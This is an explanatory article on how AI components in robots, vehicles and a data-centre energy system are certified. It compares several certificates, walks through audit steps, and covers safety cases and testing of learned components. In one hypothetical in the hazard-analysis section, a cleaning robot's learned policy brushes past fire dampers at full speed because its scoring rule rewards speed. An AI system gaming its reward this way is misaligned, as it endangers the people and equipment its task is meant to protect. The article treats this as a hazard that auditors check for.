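The first certificates under UL 3115, announced in March 2026, went to Omniconn, for a smart-building platform, and to Qcells, an energy company in the Korean Hanwha group. Qcells sells an energy management system for data centres that uses weather forecasts, electricity prices, expected load and live measurements to plan energy use. It might plan to charge the batteries overnight and draw on them during the evening peak, for example. According to UL Solutions' *Assessing AI Safety of Qcells' Data Center Energy Management System Control Component*, operators review and approve each plan before anything happens on physical equipment. The system logs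 its recommendation, the reasons and the outcome.

UL Solutions assessed one component of this system. The summary at the top of UL Solutions' press release (2026) names the entire energy management system, but the body refers to an optimisation agent within it. The case study describes an "identified AI-based control component", and Qcells' own announcement, published as North American Clean Energy's *Qcells Earns Industry's First Certification for AI-Driven Data Center Operations*, calls the component the optimisation module.

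Operator approval is also part of the intended use. Hanwha's *Qcells achieves an industry-first safety benchmark for AI energy management* (2026) contrasts AI tools that advise people with AI that dispatches batteries in real time, and presents UL 3115 as a benchmark for the more autonomous kind. As UL Solutions describes it, Qcells' component is closer to an adviser. Letting the system carry out its plans at a data centre without approval would be a different use. The protection also depends on the operators, who may read a plan less carefully after approving two hundred sensible ones.

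According to the case study, UL Solutions defined correct behaviour using the system's documented design, Qcells' risk assessment and the applicable requirements. This is reasonable, since Qcells knows its system best. But if Qcells had overlooked a hazard, UL Solutions could have missed it too, unless one of UL 3115's own requirements covered it.

It is unclear how UL Solutions carried out the assessment because the sources differ. In the interview of May 2026, Slone says the company was delivering these services "entirely through document review" in their current form, and that "physical testing is not taking place". According to the case study, UL Solutions matched Qcells' documents to the requirements and audited whether the documented processes reflected the real workflow. The case study also lists product demonstrations (some concerning faults), witnessing, tests performed by Qcells,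 and stress tests as defined in UL 3115. Hanwha writes that UL Solutions evaluated the system in simulated data-centre scenarios, and the Qcells announcement mentions scenarios drawn from actual data centres. Elsewhere in the interview, Slone also says "we test how a system responds under different conditions".

Part of this discrepancy may be a matter of wording. "Physical testing" could mean laboratory work on hardware, which a software module does not need, and UL Solutions could have read the records of tests that Qcells ran. But watching a demonstration and auditing a workflow are not document review. The company may have changed its practice between March and May, or Slone may have been describing the usual case, but the published accounts don't settle the question.

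If Qcells chose the scenarios, ran the tests and sent in the results, a buyer is trusting Qcells to have picked difficult scenarios and recorded the failures. The buyer relies on Qcells much less if UL Solutions chose the faults and watched what happened.

Slone explains that certification applies to "a specific version and use case" and shows only that the product met the criteria when UL Solutions assessed it. He adds that certification does not make the technology risk-free or permanently approved.

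### Four other certificates

Announcements about robots and vehicles use the word "certified" for objects with little in common.

| Product or organisation | Assessor and announcement | Object | Requirements | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tally, Simbe's shelf-scanning robot | UL Solutions, March 2026 | robot and charging dock | UL 3300, a safety standard for service robots | use outside shops; quality of the scanning |
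| Mornine, AiMOGA's humanoid | TÜV Rheinland, September 2025, according to AiMOGA | robot, including its radio equipment | EU machinery and radio rules; EN 18031 on cybersecurity | whether anyone assessed its learned behaviour |
| CR 30H, Dobot's robot arms | SGS, May 2026 | the arm series | only the cybersecurity requirements of ISO 10218-1:2025 | force, speed and stopping |
| Dongfeng's development centre | TÜV Rheinland, August 2026 | management processes | ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles | the safety of any particular vehicle |

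Tally's certificate comes closest to what a shopper would expect. UL Solutions (2026) says that the evaluation included testing for fire, electric shock and safe autonomous movement, and that UL 3300 is meant for places where people behave unpredictably. The US workplace safety agency OSHA has added UL 3300 to the standards it recognises. UL Solutions announced Tally's certificate on 11 March 2026 and the Qcells certificate the next day. The first "UL certification" covers a whole machine that moves among shoppers, and the second covers a software module that proposes plans to an operator.

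The Mornine claim needs more care because it comes from the maker. AiMOGA Robotics' *World's First* (2025) calls Mornine the first humanoid certified in both hardware and software under the EU framework. According to the company's breakdown, relayed by Robotics & Automation News, the machinery certificate covers mechanical, electrical and functional safety, the radio certificate covers electromagnetic compatibility and the stability of the wireless signal, and EN 18031 covers cybersecurity and data protection. The "software" in the claim therefore seems to be mainly the software that protects networks and personal data, and a robot can protect data well without moving safely around people. Mornine works in car dealerships, where it shows visitors round vehicles and talks to them in several languages. As AiMOGA describes them, none of the three certificates covers how well it does this.

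TÜV Rheinland (2025) issued a machinery certificate for another robot, XYZ Robotics' RockyOne, and described that certificate more modestly, as one of the "passes" for entering the European market.

SGS's *DOBOT's CR 30H Series Achieves ISO 10218-1:2025 Cybersecurity Compliance* (2026) concerns only the cybersecurity requirements in ISO 10218-1. The standard's title causes confusion about what was assessed on Dobot's arms, because ISO 10218-1 contains safety requirements for industrial robots. According to Robotics & Automation News, the cybersecurity requirements include access control, secure communication, protected settings and secure updates. These matter for physical safety, since an intruder who can change a speed limit can hurt someone, but meeting them does not show how hard the arm hits. SGS issued a "Verification of Conformity", though one of its managers called it a certification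 in the same article.

The article also lists certifications for Dobot's CR series as a whole, including one for safety functions, alongside payloads of up to 16 kilograms. An older certificate from SGS covers the CR3, CR5, CR10 and CR16 under ANSI/UL 1740, an American safety standard for robots, but does not list the CR 30H. A buyer who reads these documents together could assume that the CR 30H has every certification they mention.

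TÜV Rheinland (2026) certified the management processes of the product development and research centre at Dongfeng, a Chinese carmaker. The certificate does not cover any vehicle. The standard applied, ISO/PAS 8800, addresses the risk of undesired behaviour at the vehicle level caused by faults or weaknesses in AI elements, according to the scope published by BSI, the British standards body. A certificate can therefore cover something different from what its standard is about, and summarising this one as "certified to the AI safety standard for cars" would be misleading.

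There is a good reason to certify processes. Datasets and training can affect safety as much as the software does, as TÜV Rheinland points out, and an assessor who sees only the finished car cannot find out how its developers chose the data. A company that chooses its data carefully will probably build better networks on average, but it can still produce a bad one. An approved process can also coexist with an unsafe product. The implant maker PIP had an approved quality system while it was filling implants with industrial silicone.

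### Reading the Qcells certificate

Youngchoon Park, who runs Qcells' grid and energy services business, said in the company's announcement that its tools were "certifiably able to safely and securely deliver energy at the scale needed" for data centres. Suppose a data centre manager reads this while considering buying the system.

UL Solutions, a third party, concluded by March 2026 that one version of the optimisation module met the requirements of UL 3115 for a use in which operators approve the plans. The case study lists approval steps, recorded reasons, audit trails and a way to restore an earlier state, so the manager can infer that someone outside Qcells looked for them. If UL Solutions' standard terms of February 2026 apply, the certificate lasts three years, provided that Qcells passes its yearly surveillance audits and reports any change to the product.

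Park's sentence goes well beyond this. The module proposes plans, while the batteries, generators and switchgear deliver energy. An AI safety certificate covers neither this equipment nor the larger management system around the module. UL Solutions' terms also exclude any safety certification except AI safety, so a manager worried about a battery fire needs a different document.

The claim "at the scale needed" is no better supported. The published accounts mention typical conditions and simulated scenarios but don't give the size of the simulated data centres. The result may not carry over to a much bigger site, or to one with gas turbines where the scenarios had only batteries.

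The case study does not mention lower electricity bills among the things assessed, though the manager might expect them. A plan can respect every safety limit and still waste money. UL Solutions sells a separate service for verifying marketing claims, but according to its *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services*, that service covers only the reproducibility of algorithms, data privacy and the transparency of models.

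UL Solutions' terms cap its liability at the fees the customer paid. They also forbid advertising that implies the company is endorsing, guaranteeing or even "certifying" the product. Yet the company's own press release has "First Certifications" in its title, and the phrase "certifiably able" seems hard to reconcile with the rule.

The manager's best option is to ask Qcells for the assessment report. Under the terms, UL Solutions issues this report with every certificate to document the assessment and the criteria. The report should show which version UL Solutions assessed, where it drew the boundary, and perhaps who ran the stress tests.

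## How an assessment is carried out

An assessor takes about eight steps, from agreeing the scope to making the decision, to produce a report like the one the data centre manager needs. At every step, some of the evidence comes from the maker. *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) sorts evidence by how the assessor gets it. The maker discloses some of it, such as design files or a description of the training data, and the assessor has to trust that it is correct. For the rest, the maker gives the assessor access to query a learned component, look into a database or run an experiment. The assessor can also use this access to check what the maker disclosed.

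Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt (2026), in *Auditing a Robotic System for the AI Act*, tried out an audit framework on robots that clean ventilation systems in EU hospitals. The robots' controller comes from reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and a scoring rule strengthens those that lead to good results. The finished controller, called a policy, turns sensor readings into movements. The framework has to cope with a simulator that differs from a real duct, a policy that nobody can read like ordinary code, responsibility spread over several organisations, and overlapping laws. (The technical details of the duct robot in the following examples are invented.)

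### Agreeing the scope

The maker and the assessor first agree in writing on what the assessor will examine. For a robot that cleans ducts, "hospital ventilation systems" would be too broad a description of the operating conditions. The scope should give the size and material of the ducts, and state whether the robot may enter vertical shafts, whether the fans run during cleaning, and whether patients occupy the rooms the ducts lead to.

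At this point the assessor has seen little except the maker's description. A maker can steer the assessment away from a weak spot without lying, for instance by leaving out the older ducts where the robot tends to get stuck. The assessor may have no power to include them, but can insist that the report mention the exclusion.

The two sides also have to settle which requirements apply. For the duct robots, Lucaj and colleagues had to deal with the AI Act, the EU Machinery Regulation and rules specific to the field. According to *Physical AI*, an overview by the law firm CMS, the Machinery Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027. The AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems follow on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the category. An audit before those dates prepares the maker for rules that do not yet bind it. It also has to be done without harmonised standards, the EU-recognised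 documents that turn such rules into technical requirements.

Different functions of the same machine may fall under different rules. Sidley's *The EU AI Act's Machinery Exemption* (2026) gives the example of a surgical robot, in which AI that moves the arm or limits its force arguably belongs to the machinery, while AI that recognises tissue is much more likely to count as part of a medical device.

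Assessors need to examine responsibility just as carefully, because no single organisation controls everything that makes duct cleaning safe. The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it professionally. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage the system's risks, write the technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, and monitor it after sale. The deployer has to follow the instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system, and keep its logs for at least six months.

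For the duct robot, the deployer could be the hospital or a cleaning contractor, depending on who is in charge of the work. Either way, the hospital's technicians probably hold the duct drawings and switch off the fans. If the drawings omit a shaft, the robot may fall into it even though the maker did everything the law requires. An assessor who deals only with the maker would not see those drawings, so the audit plan should name the organisation responsible for each hazard and give the assessor access to its records.

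### Hazard analysis

The maker normally writes the hazard analysis and the assessor reviews it. Agreeing with a list is much easier than noticing what is missing from it, so a careful assessor drafts a short list of hazards before opening the maker's. For the duct robot, the assessor's list might include a fall down a vertical shaft, a brush that catches a technician's fingers at the access hatch, and mould spores blown into a ward of patients with weak immune systems. The robot might also jam a fire damper, the flap that closes a duct to hold back flames and smoke.

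Training can also cause dangerous behaviour. If the scoring rule rewarded the area cleaned per hour, the policy may have learned to brush past dampers at full speed because slowing down lowered its score. An assessor with access to the scoring rule can check for each hazard whether the rule ever penalised the dangerous behaviour.

A response that is safe in most situations can do harm in others. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a self-driving taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its perception software misjudged the situation, and its planning software began to pull over when the car should have stayed where it was. The duct robot's natural emergency response is to stop, but if it stops inside a fire damper, it keeps the damper from closing.

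Auditors of machine learning have little history to draw on. The aviation industry has risk registers, but Benbouzid and colleagues find nothing comparable for learned software. Public databases of AI incidents exist, but an auditor would also need to know which safeguards failed, which worked and under what conditions. As a substitute, their paper takes questions from a European Commission checklist for trustworthy AI and sorts them by stage of development. This is a reasonable start, but a general checklist won't cover specific components such as fire dampers, so a team assessing a ventilation system also needs someone who knows ventilation.

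The assessor can inspect a damper directly, but near misses are harder to discover. If operators have been pulling stuck robots out by the cable twice a week, the assessor will learn of it only from the maker's records, the hospital's records or an operator who mentions it.

### From requirements to evidence

An obligation such as "human oversight" is too general to check directly. Lucaj and colleagues show how to translate the AI Act's duties on risk management, human oversight and post-market monitoring into concrete audit criteria across the robot's life. The table illustrates this with invented criteria.

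| Obligation | Criterion for the duct robot | What the assessor can see | What the assessor takes from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | each listed hazard has a safeguard and a person responsible for it | whether the safeguard is on the robot | estimates of how often the hazard arises |
| Human oversight | an operator outside the duct can halt the robot within one second | a timed stop | training records of the operators |
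| Robustness | the policy stops at openings in dusty and clean ducts | a sample of runs in a real duct | simulation results |
| Record-keeping | the logs allow an engineer to reconstruct a fall or jam | an attempt to reconstruct one run | the assurance that no logs are missing |
| Post-market monitoring | the maker investigates every jam within a week | the files on a few jams | the total number of jams |

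The last row shows how an assessor can depend less on the maker. If the maker supplies the list of jams, the assessor can sample only from those the maker chose to record. The hospital keeps its own maintenance log, so the assessor can instead pick five jams from that log, ask the maker for its files on them, and check whether the two sets of records agree.

Many makers do not know what evidence to prepare. In KIRR Real, a German project that covered 15 AI applications, a law firm classified each application by legal risk, and the research institute Fraunhofer IPA then examined the application's technical documents. Even companies with advanced AI development needed help, according to *Bringing AI legally compliant into practice*. They asked how to provide evidence, how much documentation was enough, and when AI counts as part of a machine. Many had built on other companies' general-purpose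 models and could not easily document how those models were developed.

### Document review

The assessor now reads the maker's files against the agreed criteria. For a learned component, the files should at least cover its purpose, the training data or simulator, the scoring rule, the released versions, and the tests, including failed ones. Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025) write in *TechOps* that existing templates do not both fully cover the life cycle and meet the AI Act's documentation requirements, and they offer templates meant to do both.

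The records have to cover the machine's movements as well as its software. Yang and colleagues want them to run from sensor observations through planning decisions to control commands and their execution. If the duct robot fell, a log of commands alone could show that the policy issued a stop command, but not that the wheels kept sliding.

Sometimes the review ends early because there are too few records to examine. Benbouzid and colleagues describe a pilot audit of the vision system of GARMI, a humanoid research robot that assists elderly people. The system uses colour and depth cameras to track the person's body and analyse their facial expression. During a rehabilitation exercise, GARMI stops and goes into standby if a learned component classifies the expression as pain. Ethicists had studied the project's design at length, but the project did not yet have enough records of how its data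 and models were managed to audit the whole system.

An outsider would therefore have found plenty of material on whether a robot should help with rehabilitation, but too little on how its vision component was developed. This is forgivable in an early-stage research project, and the auditors advised on documentation templates and version control. If a company were selling the robot, the pain detector would be an inadequately documented safety feature, and the assessor should refuse to certify it.

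The paper's other pilot had the opposite problem. A supplier had built software that recommends settings for a safety-relevant machine component, and engineers choose among the recommendations. The product was close to market, and some of the data and models used to develop it were no longer accessible. Both results support starting early, which Lucaj and colleagues also recommend after their hospital audit. The two pilots took place inside the consortium that developed the procedure, so they are better evidence of whether cooperative companies can use it than of how it would work with a maker that wants to conceal problems.

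Benbouzid and colleagues colour a map of the development process to show how much of it the auditors examined. Blue marks the steps they covered, but shows only that they looked at each step's documents, roles and ownership. Yellow means "not relevant" in the main text and "expected but missing" in the captions. The difference matters to a buyer because a missing record of training data is a serious finding unless the record is irrelevant.

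### Interviews and the site visit

Interviews let the assessor compare the written procedure with what people do. The maker's manual for the duct robot may tell the operator to watch the camera picture throughout. It is better to ask "What did you do during the last run?" than "Do you watch the picture?", and preferably to ask the person who drove the robot rather than the manager. The answers are still testimony from people who work for the maker or the hospital and may be nervous about their jobs.

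On site, the assessor can check that a robot is running the approved software release, open an access hatch, and trace a single event through the files of everyone involved. The choice of robot and event matters because a maker that knows the date of the visit, as PIP did, can have one compliant machine ready for inspection.

An experiment can sometimes replace an interview. In the pilot on recommended settings, the software ranked its suggestions, and the auditors wondered whether engineers just accepted the top one. They proposed shuffling the order in a dry run. If the engineers still choose the first suggestion when a better one is lower on the list, their oversight is of little value. The same test would suit any system whose safety depends on human approval, including the Qcells module.

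### Tests

In a witnessed test, the maker's staff operate the robot while the assessor watches, whereas in an independent test the assessor or a laboratory operates it. Witnessing is cheaper, and the maker's engineers are less likely to damage a prototype. As with the Qcells stress tests, it matters a lot who picks the scenario, so the assessor might choose the duct on the morning of the test.

Benbouzid and colleagues distinguish compliance tests, which check the system against its specification, from custom tests, which the auditors design when the maker's own tests seem inadequate. Custom tests can reveal hazards that the specification overlooks, which compliance tests cannot do. But they also make audits harder to compare, because competing robots will have passed different tests.

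Most test evidence for the duct robot will probably come from simulation, because a simulator can send the robot towards a shaft ten thousand times in a night and no hospital would allow that in its ducts. But Lucaj and colleagues' central finding is that compliance evidence from simulation does not guarantee safety in the real world. They also conclude that existing audit methods, which mainly address pure software and learning from labelled examples, are insufficient for robots of this kind.

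Suppose a duct-cleaning robot detects openings with a sensor that shines a beam at the floor ahead and measures the distance. Over an opening, the distance jumps and the policy stops the robot. The air in the simulator is always clear, but in the hospital the robot's brush raises dust that reflects the beam, and the sensor detects a floor where there is none. The ten thousand simulated runs may be entirely correct and have no bearing on this failure, and another ten thousand would not help.

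An assessor who can rerun the simulations can confirm that the reported results are genuine. Checking whether the simulator resembles the building requires comparing simulated runs with real ones under matching conditions. The number of runs needed to support a claim about rare failures is a statistical matter. When planning the audit, the assessor should ask the maker early which features of a real duct the simulator leaves out, and spend the limited time in real ducts on those.

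### Findings, corrections and the decision

Assessors usually grade their findings by severity. A missing signature on one release might be minor, while a missing safeguard against a fall would be major and would normally block the certificate until the maker corrects it. The maker explains the cause and proposes a correction, and the assessor checks whether it works. Reading the maker's note that the problem is fixed is the weakest form of this check. For the dust problem, the maker might retrain the policy with simulated dust. That changes the learned component, so earlier test results may no longer apply, and the assessor has to decide which tests to repeat.

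Benbouzid and colleagues let auditors recommend remedies and supply documentation templates, and for high-risk applications they consider having auditors and developers work together through every phase. This would probably produce better robots, but it creates a problem for certification because an assessor who helped design a safeguard would later have to judge it. ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, bars them from consultancy on the products they certify. A maker can solve this by hiring one organisation for early advice and another for the certificate, though a small company may struggle to pay for both. NVIDIA's partners do this when they go from its inspection lab to an outside certifier.

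ISO/IEC 17065 also requires that someone who took no part in the evaluation make the final decision. This person works entirely from the file and has usually never seen the robot. This reduces the risk that an evaluator's attachment to the product or weariness with arguing will affect the decision, but the decision-maker cannot detect anything the evaluator left out of the file. The report should therefore state for each important result whether the assessor measured it, witnessed it or accepted it from the maker. It should also state what will trigger the next audit. Benbouzid and colleagues suggest a fixed schedule or events such as use in a new setting or a build-up of complaints.

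### Safety cases

Documentation can satisfy every item on a checklist without making clear why the robot should be considered safe. Benbouzid and colleagues also acknowledge that an auditor who checks a system only against the maker's own definition of quality will miss whatever the maker overlooked. One remedy they discuss is to have the developers write a structured argument for why the system is good enough, so that the auditor can challenge its assumptions. Safety engineers call this a safety case, and the nuclear, rail and offshore oil industries have used them for decades.

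A safety case has three kinds of parts. A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Evidence is a test result, a calculation or a record. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and usually does so by splitting a large claim into smaller ones. A fragment for one hazard of the duct robot might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The robot will not fall down a shaft while cleaning the horizontal ducts on level 3. |
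| Argument | A fall would require three failures: the operator sends the robot towards an opening, the policy does not stop at the edge, and the safety cable does not hold. |
| Evidence about the route | a camera survey of the ducts, compared with the hospital's drawings |
| Evidence about the policy | 10,000 simulated approaches and 60 approaches in a laboratory duct, without a fall |
| Evidence about the cable | a pull test at three times the robot's weight |

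Laying out the reasoning this way makes its weaknesses easier to find. The laboratory duct may have been clean, in which case neither the simulated nor the real approaches included dust. The cable holds the robot's weight, but if the operator leaves three metres of slack, the robot falls three metres before the cable tightens. The claim is therefore false as written and should include a maximum drop. The three failures may also have a common cause, because an operator who trusts the policy to stop at every edge will probably pay less attention to the route and the slack.

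The assessor can inspect the cable and repeat the pull test. The camera survey is evidence from the maker or the hospital, unless the assessor was present for it. The assessor has to judge whether the argument holds, since nobody can observe that directly.

### AMLAS and UL 4600

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a method for writing the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published it in 2021. It has six stages, here applied to the camera network of the delivery robot from the earlier sections:

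1. Scoping. The developers start from a safety requirement for the whole robot, such as stopping short of a person, and work out what the network has to contribute.
2. Requirements. They express this contribution in terms that someone can test on a network, for example the share of people it must find at three metres, including people in glare or half hidden by a trolley.
3. Data. They specify what the images must contain, and set some aside for verification.
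4. Learning. They train the network and record the choices they made and the results of their own tests.
5. Verification. People with some independence from the training team test the network on the images set aside.
6. Deployment. The developers install the network in the robot and check that the requirement still holds there, including what the robot does when the network is wrong.

Each stage comes with a template argument for the developers to complete. The main benefit for an assessor is being able to see where one stage doesn't match another. If the requirement mentions people half hidden by trolleys and the data specification does not, there is a gap before any model has been trained. AMLAS leaves it to the developers to justify the numbers, so a weak requirement can pass through all six stages.

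The original AMLAS method suits networks trained on labelled examples. A duct robot's policy learns from its own trials in a simulator, so there is no fixed set of labelled images to specify and divide. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* adapts AMLAS for this case and demonstrates the result on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without collisions.

UL 4600, the *Standard for Safety for the Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, requires the maker to present a safety case for the whole product. UL first published it in 2020, mainly with self-driving vehicles in mind. The standard gives long lists of topics for the safety case to address, including the behaviour of other road users, maintenance, software tools and known pitfalls of machine learning. Some topics are compulsory, and the maker may set others aside with a written reason. The standard prescribes no particular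 test or pass mark, but the maker has to define measurements that will show during operation whether a claim still holds. For the duct robot, one such measurement could be the number of times the cable has caught it.

The lists help makers avoid accidental omissions, which are probably the most common weakness of safety cases. But if a maker writes one bland paragraph per topic, the result can be the kind of checklist that safety cases were meant to improve on. UL 4600 requires an independent assessment, but the assessor may work for the same company if suitably separate from the developers. A product can therefore conform to UL 4600 without a third party having read its safety case.

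### Arguing that a system is safe

British defence standards describe a safety case as a "compelling" argument. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that this invites confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. Honest engineers are as prone to this as anyone. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe, as they would in a good hazard analysis.

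The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The case was still recent in 2006, when a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air and all fourteen people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that BAE Systems, which prepared the safety case, had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. It also found that those involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, had endorsed the work without properly reading the reports. Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, but he recommended making them shorter and easier to understand, and calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe.

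*Eliminative Argumentation* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2015) tries to build doubts into the argument itself. It measures confidence by how many reasons for doubt, called defeaters, the engineers have found and removed. A defeater can attack different parts of an argument. A report that the same robot fell in another hospital contradicts the claim. The discovery that the laboratory runs used an older sensor discredits the evidence. Dust leaves the evidence valid but breaks its link to the claim, because success in a clean duct does not imply success in a dirty one. The safety case records each defeater with the reason for dismissing it, or lists it as unresolved, so an assessor can see which doubts the maker considered and which it missed.

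Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) likewise calls on engineers to search for defeaters and write counter-arguments. It also offers a way to weigh evidence, by comparing how probable a result would be if a claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. For example, 60 clean runs without a fall are almost certain whether or not the policy copes with dust, because there was no dust. The ratio is 1, so these runs provide no evidence that the policy copes with dust. If a policy confused by dust would fall on one approach in ten, it would have about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of completing 20 dusty approaches without a fall. Twenty such runs without a fall would therefore be roughly eight times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false.

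These techniques do not remove the bias if the maker's own team applies them, because a team that believes in its robot can list many weak defeaters (reasons the claim might fail) and rebut them all. This is a good argument for giving the job to the assessor, who has less invested in the design. The assessor would look for defeaters, and the maker would have to answer them. This costs more than checking that documents exist, and an assessor on a fixed fee has little reason to spend an extra week on it. The contract should therefore set aside time for the search, and the report should list the defeaters that the maker could not answer.

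## What evidence can be had about a learned component

Defeaters are hardest to find where a safety case depends on a learned component, because nobody can list all the ways in which the component might be wrong. The delivery robot's camera network, for example, has to report whether a person is in the robot's path. Ideally, the assessor would have a proof of this statement:

> for every image x in X: f(x) = s(x)

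Here f(x) is the network's answer for image x, s(x) is the right answer, and X is the set of all images the camera could deliver under the declared operating conditions. The assessor can find f(x) by running the network, but nobody has written down s or X.

A written rule for s would have to cover a patient's arm hanging over the side of a bed, a visitor's reflection in a glass door, a life-size cardboard cutout of a nurse, and a child who is beside the path but running towards it. X is no easier to describe. The number of possible images from a 640-by-480-pixel colour camera has about 2.2 million digits. Nearly all of these images are noise, and nobody knows how to write a description that picks out the ones of hospital corridors. The robot's laser scanner, by contrast, measures distances, and the rule "stop if any distance is below 0.8 metres" gives a definite answer for every possible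 reading.

The final draft of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), puts the "non-existence of an a priori specification" first in its list of verification problems. A component can be trained without such a specification, but Bharadhwaj's *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (2021) points out that training gives very weak guarantees, or none, about the resulting behaviour.

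An assessor who has no full written statement of s can use two partial substitutes. People can supply the right answer for individual images, which allows tests on those examples. The assessor can also replace s with a narrower property that someone can write down, such as "a slight change in brightness must not change the answer".

What an assessor can do also depends on their access to the system. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, the assessor can only send inputs and observe outputs. White-box access adds the network's weights and intermediate calculations. Outside-the-box access covers related material, such as training data, code and internal test results.

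### Records of training and data

The records the maker produces during development should show where the images came from, who labelled them and under what instructions, which images the developers discarded, and which training run produced the weights in the released version.

An assessor can find some gaps in the training data without running the network. If the maker declares a hospital robot fit for night shifts but took all its training images between nine and five, the network has not been trained on images of a dimmed ward. ISO/IEC's draft warns that a model will be incorrect if its training data omit important cases, and that continually adding common observations can steer it away from rare but real ones. Suppose 12 of 400,000 training images show someone who has fallen and is lying on the floor. Failing on all 12 would barely lower the network's average score.

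Good records show that the developers looked for certain cases, but not that the network learned them. If all the pictures of wheelchair users came from one rehabilitation ward with a blue floor, for example, the network may have learned to associate the floor with people.

Evidence about label quality requires outside-the-box access, which means access to development material such as the labelled images. Summaries are a poor substitute for the images, because an assessor who has the images can relabel 500 drawn at random and estimate how often the original labels were wrong. Hospital images may show patients, so the maker might not be allowed to send them out, but the assessor can usually look at them on the maker's premises.

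### Tests on held-out data

In these tests, the developers run the finished network on the labelled images they set aside before training, and count the errors. This is the most common evidence about a learned component, and it directly measures how often the network is right on images of this kind. (How many images a claim about rare failures requires is a statistical question for the next section.)

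A network with a high average detection rate can still be dangerously poor at detecting some groups of people. Suppose the test set contains 2,000 images with people, and the network finds the person in 1,960 of them, or 98%. If 50 of the images show wheelchair users and the network misses 20 of those, it finds only 60% of wheelchair users. The assessor should therefore ask for separate results for each group and situation in the hazard analysis. Distance also matters, because missing someone one metre away is far worse than missing someone at the end of the corridor.

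The test images must also be independent of the training images. If developers split a video's frames at random, one frame may go into training and the almost identical next frame into the test. It is better to put all the images from any one hospital into either training or testing. Robot tests can have the same problem. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) criticises LIBERO, a popular set of simulated robot tasks, because developers often train and test their models in nearly identical environments. A high score may then show little more than that the model has memorised its training environment.

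A test set also becomes less reliable when developers use it repeatedly. If they try fifty versions of the network and release the one with the best score, part of its lead is luck. An assessor can avoid both problems by collecting new images and keeping them secret. Running the network on them requires only black-box access, whereas checking that the maker's own test set is independent requires the training data.

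### Tests under deliberate variation

Held-out images usually come from the same cameras and places as the training images. In a variation test, the tester deliberately changes conditions, for example by dimming the lights or shifting the camera, and measures the effect on performance. Owotogbe and colleagues emphasise that evidence that a network copes with one type of change does not establish that it copes with others. Passing a test with image noise, for example, is little evidence that a network will cope with fog.

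RoboLab, a recent example, tests vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into robot actions. The researchers, most of them at NVIDIA, built 120 simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl, and ran each model ten times on every task. The developers had trained all the models on recordings of a real robot arm, so none had been trained in the simulator. The best model, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, completed 28.0% of its attempts, and 15.3% when the instructions for the same tasks were vaguer. NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6 completed 7.2% with the normal wording.

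The researchers then varied the conditions on two simple tasks. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, for π0.5 and two older models from the same company.

| Change | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim light | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| Moving shadows | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Different table surfaces | 87.5 | 60 | 22.5 |
| Objects moved by up to 10 cm | 95 | 55 | 22.5 |
| Objects moved by up to 30 cm | 62.5 | 35 | 17.5 |
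| External camera moved | 85 | 45 | 50 |
| Wrist camera moved | 60 | 25 | 10 |

Lighting hardly affected π0.5's performance, but object layout and wrist camera position did. The paper concludes that the models were robust to lighting, which is much truer of π0.5 than of π0. The results table has no row for the unchanged tasks, so the exact drops in performance are unclear, and each figure is rough because there were few attempts. Newer models may well do better.

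An assessor could still use such results. If success depends on the wrist camera, knocking it against a door frame is a hazard, and the certificate should require staff to check the camera's position. The operating conditions also include nurses who say "take this away" instead of naming the tray and the kitchen.

Success rates miss some dangerous behaviour. RoboLab judges success by where the objects end up, so an attempt can count as a success even if the robot first grabbed the wrong object. The benchmark therefore records wrong grasps, dropped objects and collisions separately. A hospital robot that knocks over a drip stand has behaved dangerously, even if it then delivers the right medicine.

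It is also uncertain how well the simulated results carry over to real robots. RoboLab's ranking of the four models with results in both settings matched the ranking from RoboArena, a set of tests on real robots. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so the match is encouraging but could be luck. A matching ranking also doesn't mean that a model with a 28% success rate in simulation will have the same rate on a real table.

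Variation tests need only black-box access, plus a simulator or a robot that the tester is allowed to risk damaging. Their main limitation is the number of combinations of conditions. Seven conditions with five settings each give 78,125 combinations. A network that copes with glare and with a wet floor separately might still fail when the wet floor reflects the glare.

### Formal verification

*LEAP* (2026), a paper on robot control, observes that the usual ways of running robots on large models share a weakness. People discover that an action was invalid only after the robot has tried it and failed. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to settle a question about a network for a whole range of inputs in advance. The best-known property is local robustness:

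> for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε: f(x′) = f(x)

In words, every input x′ within distance ε of x gets the same output as x. The distance, written ‖·‖∞, is the largest change in any single pixel value. Pixel brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, so with ε = 2/255, each value may move up or down by at most two steps, which is barely visible. Even for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the number of such variants has more than 2,000 digits, and a proof covers all of them.

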